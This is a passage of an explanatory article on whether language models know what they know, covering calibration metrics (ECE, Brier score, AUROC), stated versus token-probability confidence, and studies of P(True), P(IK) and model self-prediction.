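# Whether language models know what they know: stated confidence, calibration and the influence of the prompt

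## Confidence, calibration and the two sources a model answers from

A large language model, the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program that continues text. When asked how sure it is of an answer, it will usually reply with a number or a phrase, such as 90% or "fairly confident". Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, just as a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain.

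Users have little besides a model's stated confidence to judge its answers by, since wrong answers tend to be as fluent as right ones. But developers rarely publish calibration figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) examined the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included a calibration score. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a full survey.

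### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. More often, the software sharpens or flattens the probabilities using a setting called the temperature, then draws a token at random according to the adjusted probabilities. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

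The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers train the model on a very large amount of text to produce a base model, which can continue a document but hasn't been taught to act as an assistant. In post-training, they teach it to do so by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether a maths answer is correct.

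*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats a base model as a probability distribution over text that approximates the text it learned from. The model's probabilities therefore estimate what is likely to be written next. They track truth only to the extent that people write true things, so a common mistake can presumably get a substantial probability. After post-training, the probabilities are less reliable even as estimates of what people would write, because the rewards have shifted them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training makes their calibration worse even where it improves their answers.

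A model's answer can draw on parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training, and on local information, which is whatever the prompt supplies, such as a retrieved document, a hint, an earlier turn of the conversation or a claim by the user. Asked when a company was founded, a model may recall the year or copy it from a web page that a search tool has pasted into the prompt. It is hard to tell from the output which source the model used. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) classifies whatever the prompt entails as contextual knowledge and everything else in the output as parametric. This definition can be applied without looking inside the model, but it counts a fact from the prompt as contextual even if the model would have produced it anyway.

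Either source can be unreliable. A prompt may contain a false passage or contradict what the model learned, and what the model learned may also contradict itself. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the term intra-memory conflict for cases where the training data contained incompatible versions of a fact, as happens when facts change over time or are disputed.

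A model's confidence should depend on the source of its answer, and early evidence suggests that it can. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a model to estimate the probability that it could answer a question. They trained it only on bare questions, but the probability rose when they added a relevant document to the prompt. It also rose for maths problems when they added a correct hint. Asking whether a model knows something therefore requires specifying what is in the prompt.

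### The signals of confidence

Token probability comes free with every answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, instead. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a product of 0.72 and a geometric mean of about 0.85. A harder problem is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" name the same man but split the probability between them. To avoid this, they listed the options with letters, so that each answer became a single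 token.

Agreement among repeated samples is another signal. The researcher asks the same question many times and sees how far the answers scatter. Entropy measures the scatter:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when every sample is the same and grows as the answers spread out. Different wordings of the same answer also raise it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a remedy called semantic entropy, which groups two answers together if each implies the other and then computes entropy over the groups. Suppose ten samples contain "Washington" five times, "George Washington" three times and "Jefferson" twice. The entropy is about 1.03 over the three strings (with natural logarithms) and 0.50 over the two meanings.

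Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who saw this scatter would conclude that the model was guessing, but a user sees only one answer. Answers that agree can also be wrong. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the word has only one.

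Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is the number or phrase that a model writes when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right. A large part of its appeal is that it needs no access to the model's probabilities, and researchers can request it for almost any task. Two related measures, named by Kadavath and colleagues, also recur in the literature. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct. The researcher shows the model the answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability of the token for "true". P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability a model gives that it can answer a question, before anyone has proposed an answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document or a hint.

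A model can also show uncertainty by hedging ("this was probably in the 1920s"), expressing doubt, or abstaining (declining to answer). These are the signals that ordinary users read. They are informative only if they vary with the quality of the answer, which they don't when a model hedges on everything.

These signals can disagree because they measure different things. When a question has several good answers ("name a French novelist"), the samples vary and each token probability is lower, even though the model isn't missing any knowledge. Stated confidence is itself generated text with its own token probabilities, and nothing in the architecture makes it match the probability of the answer before it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability on the same questions and finds that average stated confidence is 25 to 60 percentage points higher,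 depending on the model.

Part of the disagreement between stated confidence and token probability comes from how researchers measure them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change alone reversed which of the two measures was better calibrated. A model's token probability for an answer therefore depends on the text before it, and most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt rather than from where the answer began.

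A cutoff can manufacture disagreement too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 831 cases into high and low confidence at a threshold of 0.5 and finds 90 in which the stated figure was low and the behavioural one high, against 9 of the reverse. That looks like a strong tendency to hedge. But in eight of the nine experimental conditions stated confidence never got above 0.5 at all, so it could hardly have counted as high. Without the cutoff, the average difference between the two signals was −0.006. (The stated figures had already been through a calibration step, which may account for some of that closeness.)

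Still, not all of the disagreement is an artefact. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracks both signals across two turns of a conversation. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the probability of the answer rose but stated confidence did not in 172 of 200 cases. Other models did not show this exact pattern, but their signals disagreed in other ways.

### Calibration and discrimination

Write $c_i$ for the confidence attached to answer $i$, by whichever signal, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every standard metric needs only these two numbers per question. Perfect calibration means that, for every level of confidence $p$,

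$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

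$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for ignorance. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one, so it is a candidate training target.

Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is forbidding but the idea is simple. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $c^+$ and $c^-$, and ask how often the right one has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half:

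$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

Three imaginary models answer the same ten questions, and all get the same six right. Model A attaches 90% confidence to every answer, and Model B attaches 60%. Model C attaches 90% to the six right answers and 20% to the four wrong ones.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
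|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% on the six right, 20% on the four wrong | 0.14 | 0.022 | 1 |

For A, all ten answers fall in one bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE is 0.30. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33. Every answer has the same confidence, right or wrong, so AUROC is 0.5.

For B, confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so ECE is exactly zero and B is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, because B attaches the same number to all of them. A user who trusts only answers above some threshold will trust all ten or none, wherever she sets the threshold. B's confidence does match how often it is right overall, which helps her decide whether to use the model at all, but not whether to trust a particular answer.

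C has the worse ECE of the two. Its six answers at 90% confidence were all right and its four at 20% were all wrong, so the weighted gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. Yet any threshold between 20% and 90% keeps the six right answers and drops the four wrong ones, because the right answer has the higher confidence in all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

The Brier score ranks C first by a wide margin. The score has three parts. The first reflects how mixed the outcomes are, and at 60% accuracy it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every model. Poor calibration adds 0.09 for A, nothing for B and 0.022 for C. Separating right answers from wrong ones subtracts the full 0.24 for C but nothing for A or B.

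Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as the less useful measure for deployment because it ignores whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This is a fair objection, since a model that attached 30% to its right answers and 20% to its wrong ones would also score a perfect 1. But poor calibration is easier to repair than an inability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone with a set of graded answers can learn that C is nearly always right when it says "90%" and nearly never right when it says "20%", and rescale accordingly. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature adjustment largely recalibrated a post-trained model whose probabilities had looked badly off. Rescaling can't help B, because it gives every answer the same number.

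The metrics also have weaknesses. ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins, while others use bins of equal width. AUROC depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model, since very easy questions are easy to tell apart from very hard ones. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-monitoring in language models, recommends measures from psychology that correct for this by comparing how well confidence tracks accuracy with how well the model does the task. These measures are hard to apply to free-form answers, and ECE, the Brier score and AUROC remain the most common metrics.

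### Having, reporting and using self-knowledge

Whether a model "knows what it knows" involves three separate questions: whether the model contains information about how reliable its answer is, whether it reports that information when asked, and whether it acts on it, for example by abstaining or looking something up. A yes to one does not settle the others.

Researchers often look for information inside a model by fitting a linear probe, a simple predictor that takes the model's internal activations as input. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small open models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted an error in an earlier step of some of them. A probe could tell the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But when asked for their confidence in a fixed format, the models gave only two values, with indistinguishable error rates,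 so their stated confidence did not reflect the information the probe had found.

The same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, so it had detected the planted error, not the reliability of the answer. Similarly, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) finds that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. Such an estimate may be useful, but it reflects knowledge about the question more than knowledge about the model itself.

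Liu and colleagues distinguish calibration against accuracy from faithful calibration, which is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its internal uncertainty. A model can have one without the other. For example, if a model gives the same false answer in every sample and writes "95% sure" beside it, its stated confidence matches its internal uncertainty but not its accuracy.

The most direct test of whether models act on their confidence comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, a thousand multiple-choice questions and recorded the models' confidence in each answer. Then they asked the same questions again with an extra option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted which questions each model would abstain on in the second far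 better than the questions' difficulty or subject did. To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, they steered Gemma by adding to its activations a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. Steering towards high confidence made Gemma abstain less, and steering the other way made it abstain more.

Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. So a model can act on something that its stated confidence only partly reflects. The prompt favored abstention, since it urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option (all of them had one). Even so, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained only 4% of the time, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

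Researchers who disagree about stated confidence tend to start from one of three views. The first, which dates back to Kadavath and colleagues, is that models can judge their own answers, and that large models do so rather well when the question has the right format. The second, which Liu and colleagues report among the objections to self-monitoring in models, is that a model's expressions of confidence or doubt reproduce patterns in its human-written training text and do not measure how reliable the answer is. The third is that models have to be trained to express calibrated confidence. Its supporters can cite *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), which found that the stated confidence of ten models was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy before fine-tuning and much better correlated after it.

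## The view that models can judge their own answers

The case for this view still rests on experiments published in 2022 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, almost always as base models. They began with the easy task of having the models assign probabilities to answers that other people had written. They then asked whether a model could do the same for its own answers, and finally for questions it hadn't answered yet.

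### Choosing among lettered options

The lettered format for multiple-choice questions, as in (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington, (C) Michael Jackson, reduces each answer to a single token and also shows the model all the options before it picks one. BIG Bench, a large collection of test tasks from many research groups, lists the options without letters by default, and the model has to write out its choice in full. Calibration was poorer with this default format than with the lettered one.

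When the answer options were labelled with letters, the probabilities that the 52-billion-parameter model gave them came close to how often they were correct. This held for the BIG Bench multiple-choice tasks taken together, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt contained a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). Accuracy and calibration showed no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks, so a model could be weak at a task and still be well calibrated on it.

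Choosing among options only requires comparing them. A model can prefer Washington to Obama and Jackson without judging whether Washington is right. To test for that judgment, the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". On MMLU, accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model picked the new option too rarely, and giving it 5 or 20 solved examples didn't fix this. The result weakens the case for self-knowledge, because "none of the above" is the one option that requires rejecting all the others.

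A true/false format worked better. The researchers showed models a question with one proposed answer, either the right one or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. So it could judge answers one at a time, at least when the wrong ones were picked at random from a list and were often easy to reject.

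### P(True): judging an answer the model has produced

To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues used the true/false format to have the model judge its own answers. They sampled an answer at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unadjusted, and gave it back to the model in a second prompt as a proposed answer. The second prompt does not identify the answer as the model's own, and they note that a model has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's.

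The researchers tested self-evaluation on trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic, school maths word problems (GSM8K), short Python programs (HumanEval) and supplying a missing word in a story (LAMBADA). A model's own mistakes are harder for it to catch than random wrong options, because it produced them as probable answers. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

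Without graded examples from the same task in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated. It was typically near 50%, and on arithmetic almost every answer scored above 50%, right or wrong. Even so, the largest model's right answers scored noticeably higher than its wrong ones. Adding examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so the examples mostly taught the model what scale to use.

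Kadavath and colleagues got a further gain by sampling five of the model's answers to a question and showing it all five before asking whether a particular one was correct. If the question was who the third president of the United States was, the list might be Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson, Washington, and the model would be asked whether Monroe is correct. This helped significantly on the short-answer tasks and less on programs and maths solutions. A list of short answers makes it easy to see whether the model repeats an answer. Long solutions rarely repeat word for word, which may be why they benefited less.

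Combining comparison samples with 20 graded examples gave the best Brier score on every task. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more accurate than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers concluded that models were improving faster at checking answers than at producing them.

Counting how often the samples agree is an alternative to asking the model to judge its own answers, but on HumanEval it worked less well as the models grew. The larger models wrote many different correct programs, so disagreement among samples no longer meant that the model was guessing.

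### P(IK): predicting success before answering

To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and counted the right ones. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a classifier head, a small extra output that turns the model's activations at the end of the question into a single probability, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. For a question that the model gets right a fraction $q$ of the time, the training loss for a predicted probability $p$ is

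$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest when $p = q$, so, like the Brier score, it rewards the true probability.

P(IK) is therefore not stated confidence. The researchers considered having the model write a percentage when asked how confidently it could answer, but early experiments brought no major gains, so they continued with the head. P(IK) also measures success more than knowledge, since a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three-quarters of the time if it picks at random.

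The main question was whether a head trained only on trivia would work on other tasks. The table gives results for the largest model, with AUROC followed by the Brier score. The right-hand column is for a head trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python functions together. Neither head was trained on GSM8K.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
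| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The head trained on trivia could separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, and it did this even better on arithmetic than on trivia. It had modest success on Python and did only slightly better than chance on story completion. Transfer was better in larger models.

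Calibration transferred worse than discrimination. The trivia head was mostly underconfident on other tasks, and on story completion it gave low probabilities across the board. Its Brier score there, 0.431, is far worse than the 0.25 baseline for ignorance. Training on four tasks repaired those four. On GSM8K, however, the broader training turned underconfidence into overconfidence. (The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should, because the model fails most of those problems and a low guess is usually right.)

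P(IK) can rise a lot when the prompt contains a relevant document. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

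For the maths problems, the researchers supplied worked solutions as hints. P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of a correct solution. Wrong hints, made from the model's own failed attempts, produced lower scores than correct hints, though not as low as they should have been. Solutions to unrelated problems lowered P(IK). So the head was sensitive to whether a hint was relevant and, less reliably, to whether it was right.

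### Asking for a number after post-training

The 2022 results concern base models and mostly rely on probabilities read from the model's output or from an added head. People who use chatbots have post-trained models and can only ask the model how confident it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested whether asking works in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They gave each of five chat models of that time 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA.

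They compared stated confidence with the probability of the model's answer. Most of the companies did not release token probabilities, so they estimated the answer's probability by asking each question ten times and taking the share of samples that gave the most common answer. For stated confidence they tried several prompts. With one of the best, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and they kept the guess with the highest probability. The table shows ECE for the sampled probability first, then for stated confidence under the four-guess prompt.

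| Model | Trivia | Science exam | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.231 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among sampled answers in 14 of the 15 comparisons, often with half the error or less. Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning in post-training concentrates probability on the answers that people prefer, so the samples agree with one another even when they are wrong. Asking for several guesses also helped. With a single guess, stated confidence was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and its advantage on the science questions was smaller. GPT-4's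 ECE on those questions was 0.201 with one guess and 0.056 with four. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. A chain of reasoning before the answer did not help.

These are large gains in calibration, but discrimination improved much less. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every possible cutoff. GPT-4's score went from 0.950 to 0.959 on trivia and from 0.820 to 0.815 on science. It rose clearly only on TruthfulQA, from 0.462 to 0.619. Claude 1's score on trivia fell from 0.915 to 0.814. So asking for a number often gave a more realistic estimate of overall accuracy without making wrong answers much easier to find.

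P(True) did not carry over well to GPT-3.5, where a sampled version had an ECE of 0.164 on trivia and 0.312 on science, worse than asking the model to give its confidence as a number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that later studies have replicated and extended the 2022 findings, but that models asked to state their confidence are mostly overconfident.

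### Self-knowledge or knowledge of the question

Question difficulty could also explain all these results. Some questions are hard for everyone, and a model that can recognise them can lower its confidence without using any information about itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) makes this point about research on models in general, noting that lower confidence on questions that seem difficult may improve reliability without reflecting any self-knowledge. The results with documents and hints don't establish self-knowledge either, because anyone who saw the Idaho article would expect it to help a reader.

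Kadavath and colleagues tested for this problem with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different training data. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset. Model B was trained on one pass through the same dataset, mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. After P(IK) training, the researchers looked only at trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There were 650 that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

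If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, each model should have scored the two groups about the same. A averaged 0.463 on the questions that only it could answer and 0.408 on those that only B could answer. B averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model therefore gave higher scores to the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points.

A second test swapped the training data, so that each model learned to predict the other's successes as well as its own. The two models predicted A's results almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.8633 for A and 0.8631 for B. B predicted its own results better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.8717 compared with 0.8460. On average, a model's AUROC for its own results was about 0.013 higher than the other model's. The paper calls these results mixed but encouraging.

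Later work has made this comparison the standard test. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access to its own state should report on that state better than another model can from the same outside information, not just better than chance.

The best evidence that models can judge their own answers comes from tests of how well they predict their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained one model on facts about how it behaves and a second, stronger model on the same facts about the first. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better in new cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar advantage for explanations. A model's explanation of its own answer was more helpful for predicting what it would do next than another model's explanation, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage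 could come from the model seeing its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any.

Other studies have found little or no evidence that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models with about 8 billion parameters learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their answers, and neither predicted its own changes better than the other model did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave and compared the replies with what they did. A model's own replies scored 0.24 as predictions of its behaviour, while the average of other models' replies about themselves scored 0.35. An average is less noisy than a single reply, which may explain some of that lead. But in a separate set of test questions, a model's replies matched its own behaviour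 only slightly better than they matched that of other models, at 0.27 against 0.25.

Predicting whether an answer is correct differs from predicting how a model will behave, because correctness also depends on the facts. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When both models could see Llama's response, Qwen predicted its correctness better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers helped more than being the model that had produced the response.

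To remove that advantage, Xiao and colleagues hid the answers, which turns the task into a version of P(IK). The two models then performed about equally well. In predicting Qwen's correctness, Qwen scored 0.763 and Llama 0.732. In predicting Llama's, Qwen scored 0.753 and Llama 0.747. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, and their results are compatible with a little. Averaged over both directions, self-prediction was better by about 0.012 here, and by 0.009 and 0.005 in two pairs of smaller models. These differences are no larger than the effect from 2022 and are small enough to be noise.

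Another comparison used five smaller models without any training. Qwen3-8B judged the answers of the other four with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.84, while those four judged their own answers with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.72.

A small advantage might be hard to see because models of similar size mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, put this agreement at about 80% for factual questions and 75% for maths. A predictor built on one model can therefore work well on another by detecting which questions are hard for both. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict each model's correctness, and tested the probes only on questions where one of the two models being compared was right and the other wrong.

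A model's own activations gave no consistent advantage on the full test sets. They gave an advantage on the disputed factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but none on maths problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that factual recall depends on what a particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends on the problem itself and any model can detect it.

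The factual advantage is real but small. With a larger model added to the comparison as a rival source, the gain in AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034, and two of the nine gains were no longer statistically significant. These figures imply that even the models' own probes scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the disputed questions.

Stated confidence shows even less sign of self-knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model in a pair said yes and the other said no, the one that said yes was barely more likely to do better, and that small advantage disappeared after accounting for one model being stronger overall. Models appeared to show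 more self-knowledge in maths because the reasoning models were solving the problem before they replied. Yes-or-no replies may hide finer differences in confidence, but they are much like the replies a user gets by asking "can you answer this?"

The objection that confidence is just a model's opinion of how difficult a question is can also be overstated. If it were true, a model's difficulty ratings should predict which questions it will get wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had models rate how hard exam questions are for students, and the ratings predicted the models' own errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55. However, questions that are hard for students may be easy for a model.

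A trained head may also learn to predict how consistently the model would pick the same option, rather than the question's difficulty or the answer's correctness. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* repeated the P(IK) experiment with ten open models and compared the trained confidence with both consistency and accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. For arithmetic, where the test problems were closer to the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Predicting consistency might count as a modest form of self-knowledge, since consistency is a fact about the model. But confidence that tracks consistency is misleading when the model reliably picks the same wrong answer.

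For anyone who only wants to know which answers to trust, it doesn't matter much whether the judgement comes from self-knowledge. But if it doesn't, another model may judge an answer better than the model that gave it. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, including its own, and another copy on its own answers alone. The first copy predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835, though it was trained on about eight times as many graded answers. It also predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct far better than Llama3-70B's own P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.849 against 0.584.

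The general predictor transferred better to new models than to new questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.017 on Phi-3-mini, a model not used to train it, but 0.105 when it moved from MMLU to TriviaQA. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced that error to 0.031.

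## The view that stated confidence imitates people and does not measure reliability

Most of the evidence that models can judge their own answers comes from probabilities that researchers read off the output, or from predictors they trained. But when a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, the number it writes is text like the rest of its reply. Suppose people mostly write something like "90%" when they state their confidence in an answer, whether or not they are right. A model that has learned this habit will write "90%" too, so users can't tell from the number whether its answer is right.

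### The argument from training text

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, make the general case. Theirs is a position paper, and what it offers on this point is an argument, not an experiment. A language model learns from descriptions of the world, and descriptions leave things out. When an analyst sums up an insurer's claims records in a sentence, most of the figures disappear. Call the records $D$, the description $T(D)$ and the model's output $Y$. If the model sees the records only through the description, a standard theorem of information theory gives

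$$I(D;Y) \le I(D;T(D))$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. However large the model is, its output can't reveal more about the records than the description did.

They take a similar view of confidence. Text teaches a model how people talk about being sure, but not how often they were right to be sure. Calibration then has to come from outside, for example by rescaling the model's confidence against graded answers. (All three authors list the company Duo Dimensio as an affiliation, and the paper promotes an alternative kind of model that they have been developing for insurance and cybersecurity.)

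The theorem is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion about confidence than about insurance claims. Reliability is a property of the model itself, not a record that somebody described badly, so the model's activations could carry information about it that no training text contained. The argument therefore gives a reason not to expect calibrated statements from pre-training alone, but experiments are needed to determine whether the statements are in fact uninformative.

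### Round numbers near the top of the scale

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough early experiments, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They wanted methods that would work on commercial models whose users see only text, and divided the task into three choices: how to word the prompt, how to collect several replies, and how to combine them into one answer with one confidence level.

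They tried five prompts. The plain one asks for an answer and the model's confidence in it. A second asks for step-by-step reasoning first (chain of thought). A third gives the model its answer back in a separate chat and asks how likely it is to be correct. A fourth asks for a confidence in each step of the reasoning, which they then multiplied together. The last asks for several guesses with a probability for each, as Tian and colleagues had done.

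To collect several replies, they repeated the same prompt, paraphrased the question, or added a misleading hint, on the theory that a model that is sure of its answer will stick to it. The simplest way to combine the replies is to count how many agree. One alternative weights each reply by its stated confidence. Another, called Pair-Rank, ignores the stated numbers and uses only the order in which the model lists its guesses. It fits a probability $P$ to each answer so that the chance of answer $u$ appearing before answer $v$ is

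$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}$$

The researchers tested five models on eight question sets, which covered commonsense, school maths, dates, counting objects, professional law and business ethics. With the plain prompt, the models mostly gave confidence scores that were multiples of 5, and most scores were between 80% and 100%. This range hardly changed when the researchers told ChatGPT that it was "confident" or "cautious". The table gives averages over the eight sets.

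| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

The first two models barely beat chance, so their confidence was nearly useless for finding wrong answers. GPT-4's AUROC ranged from 0.52 on counting objects to 0.81 on maths word problems.

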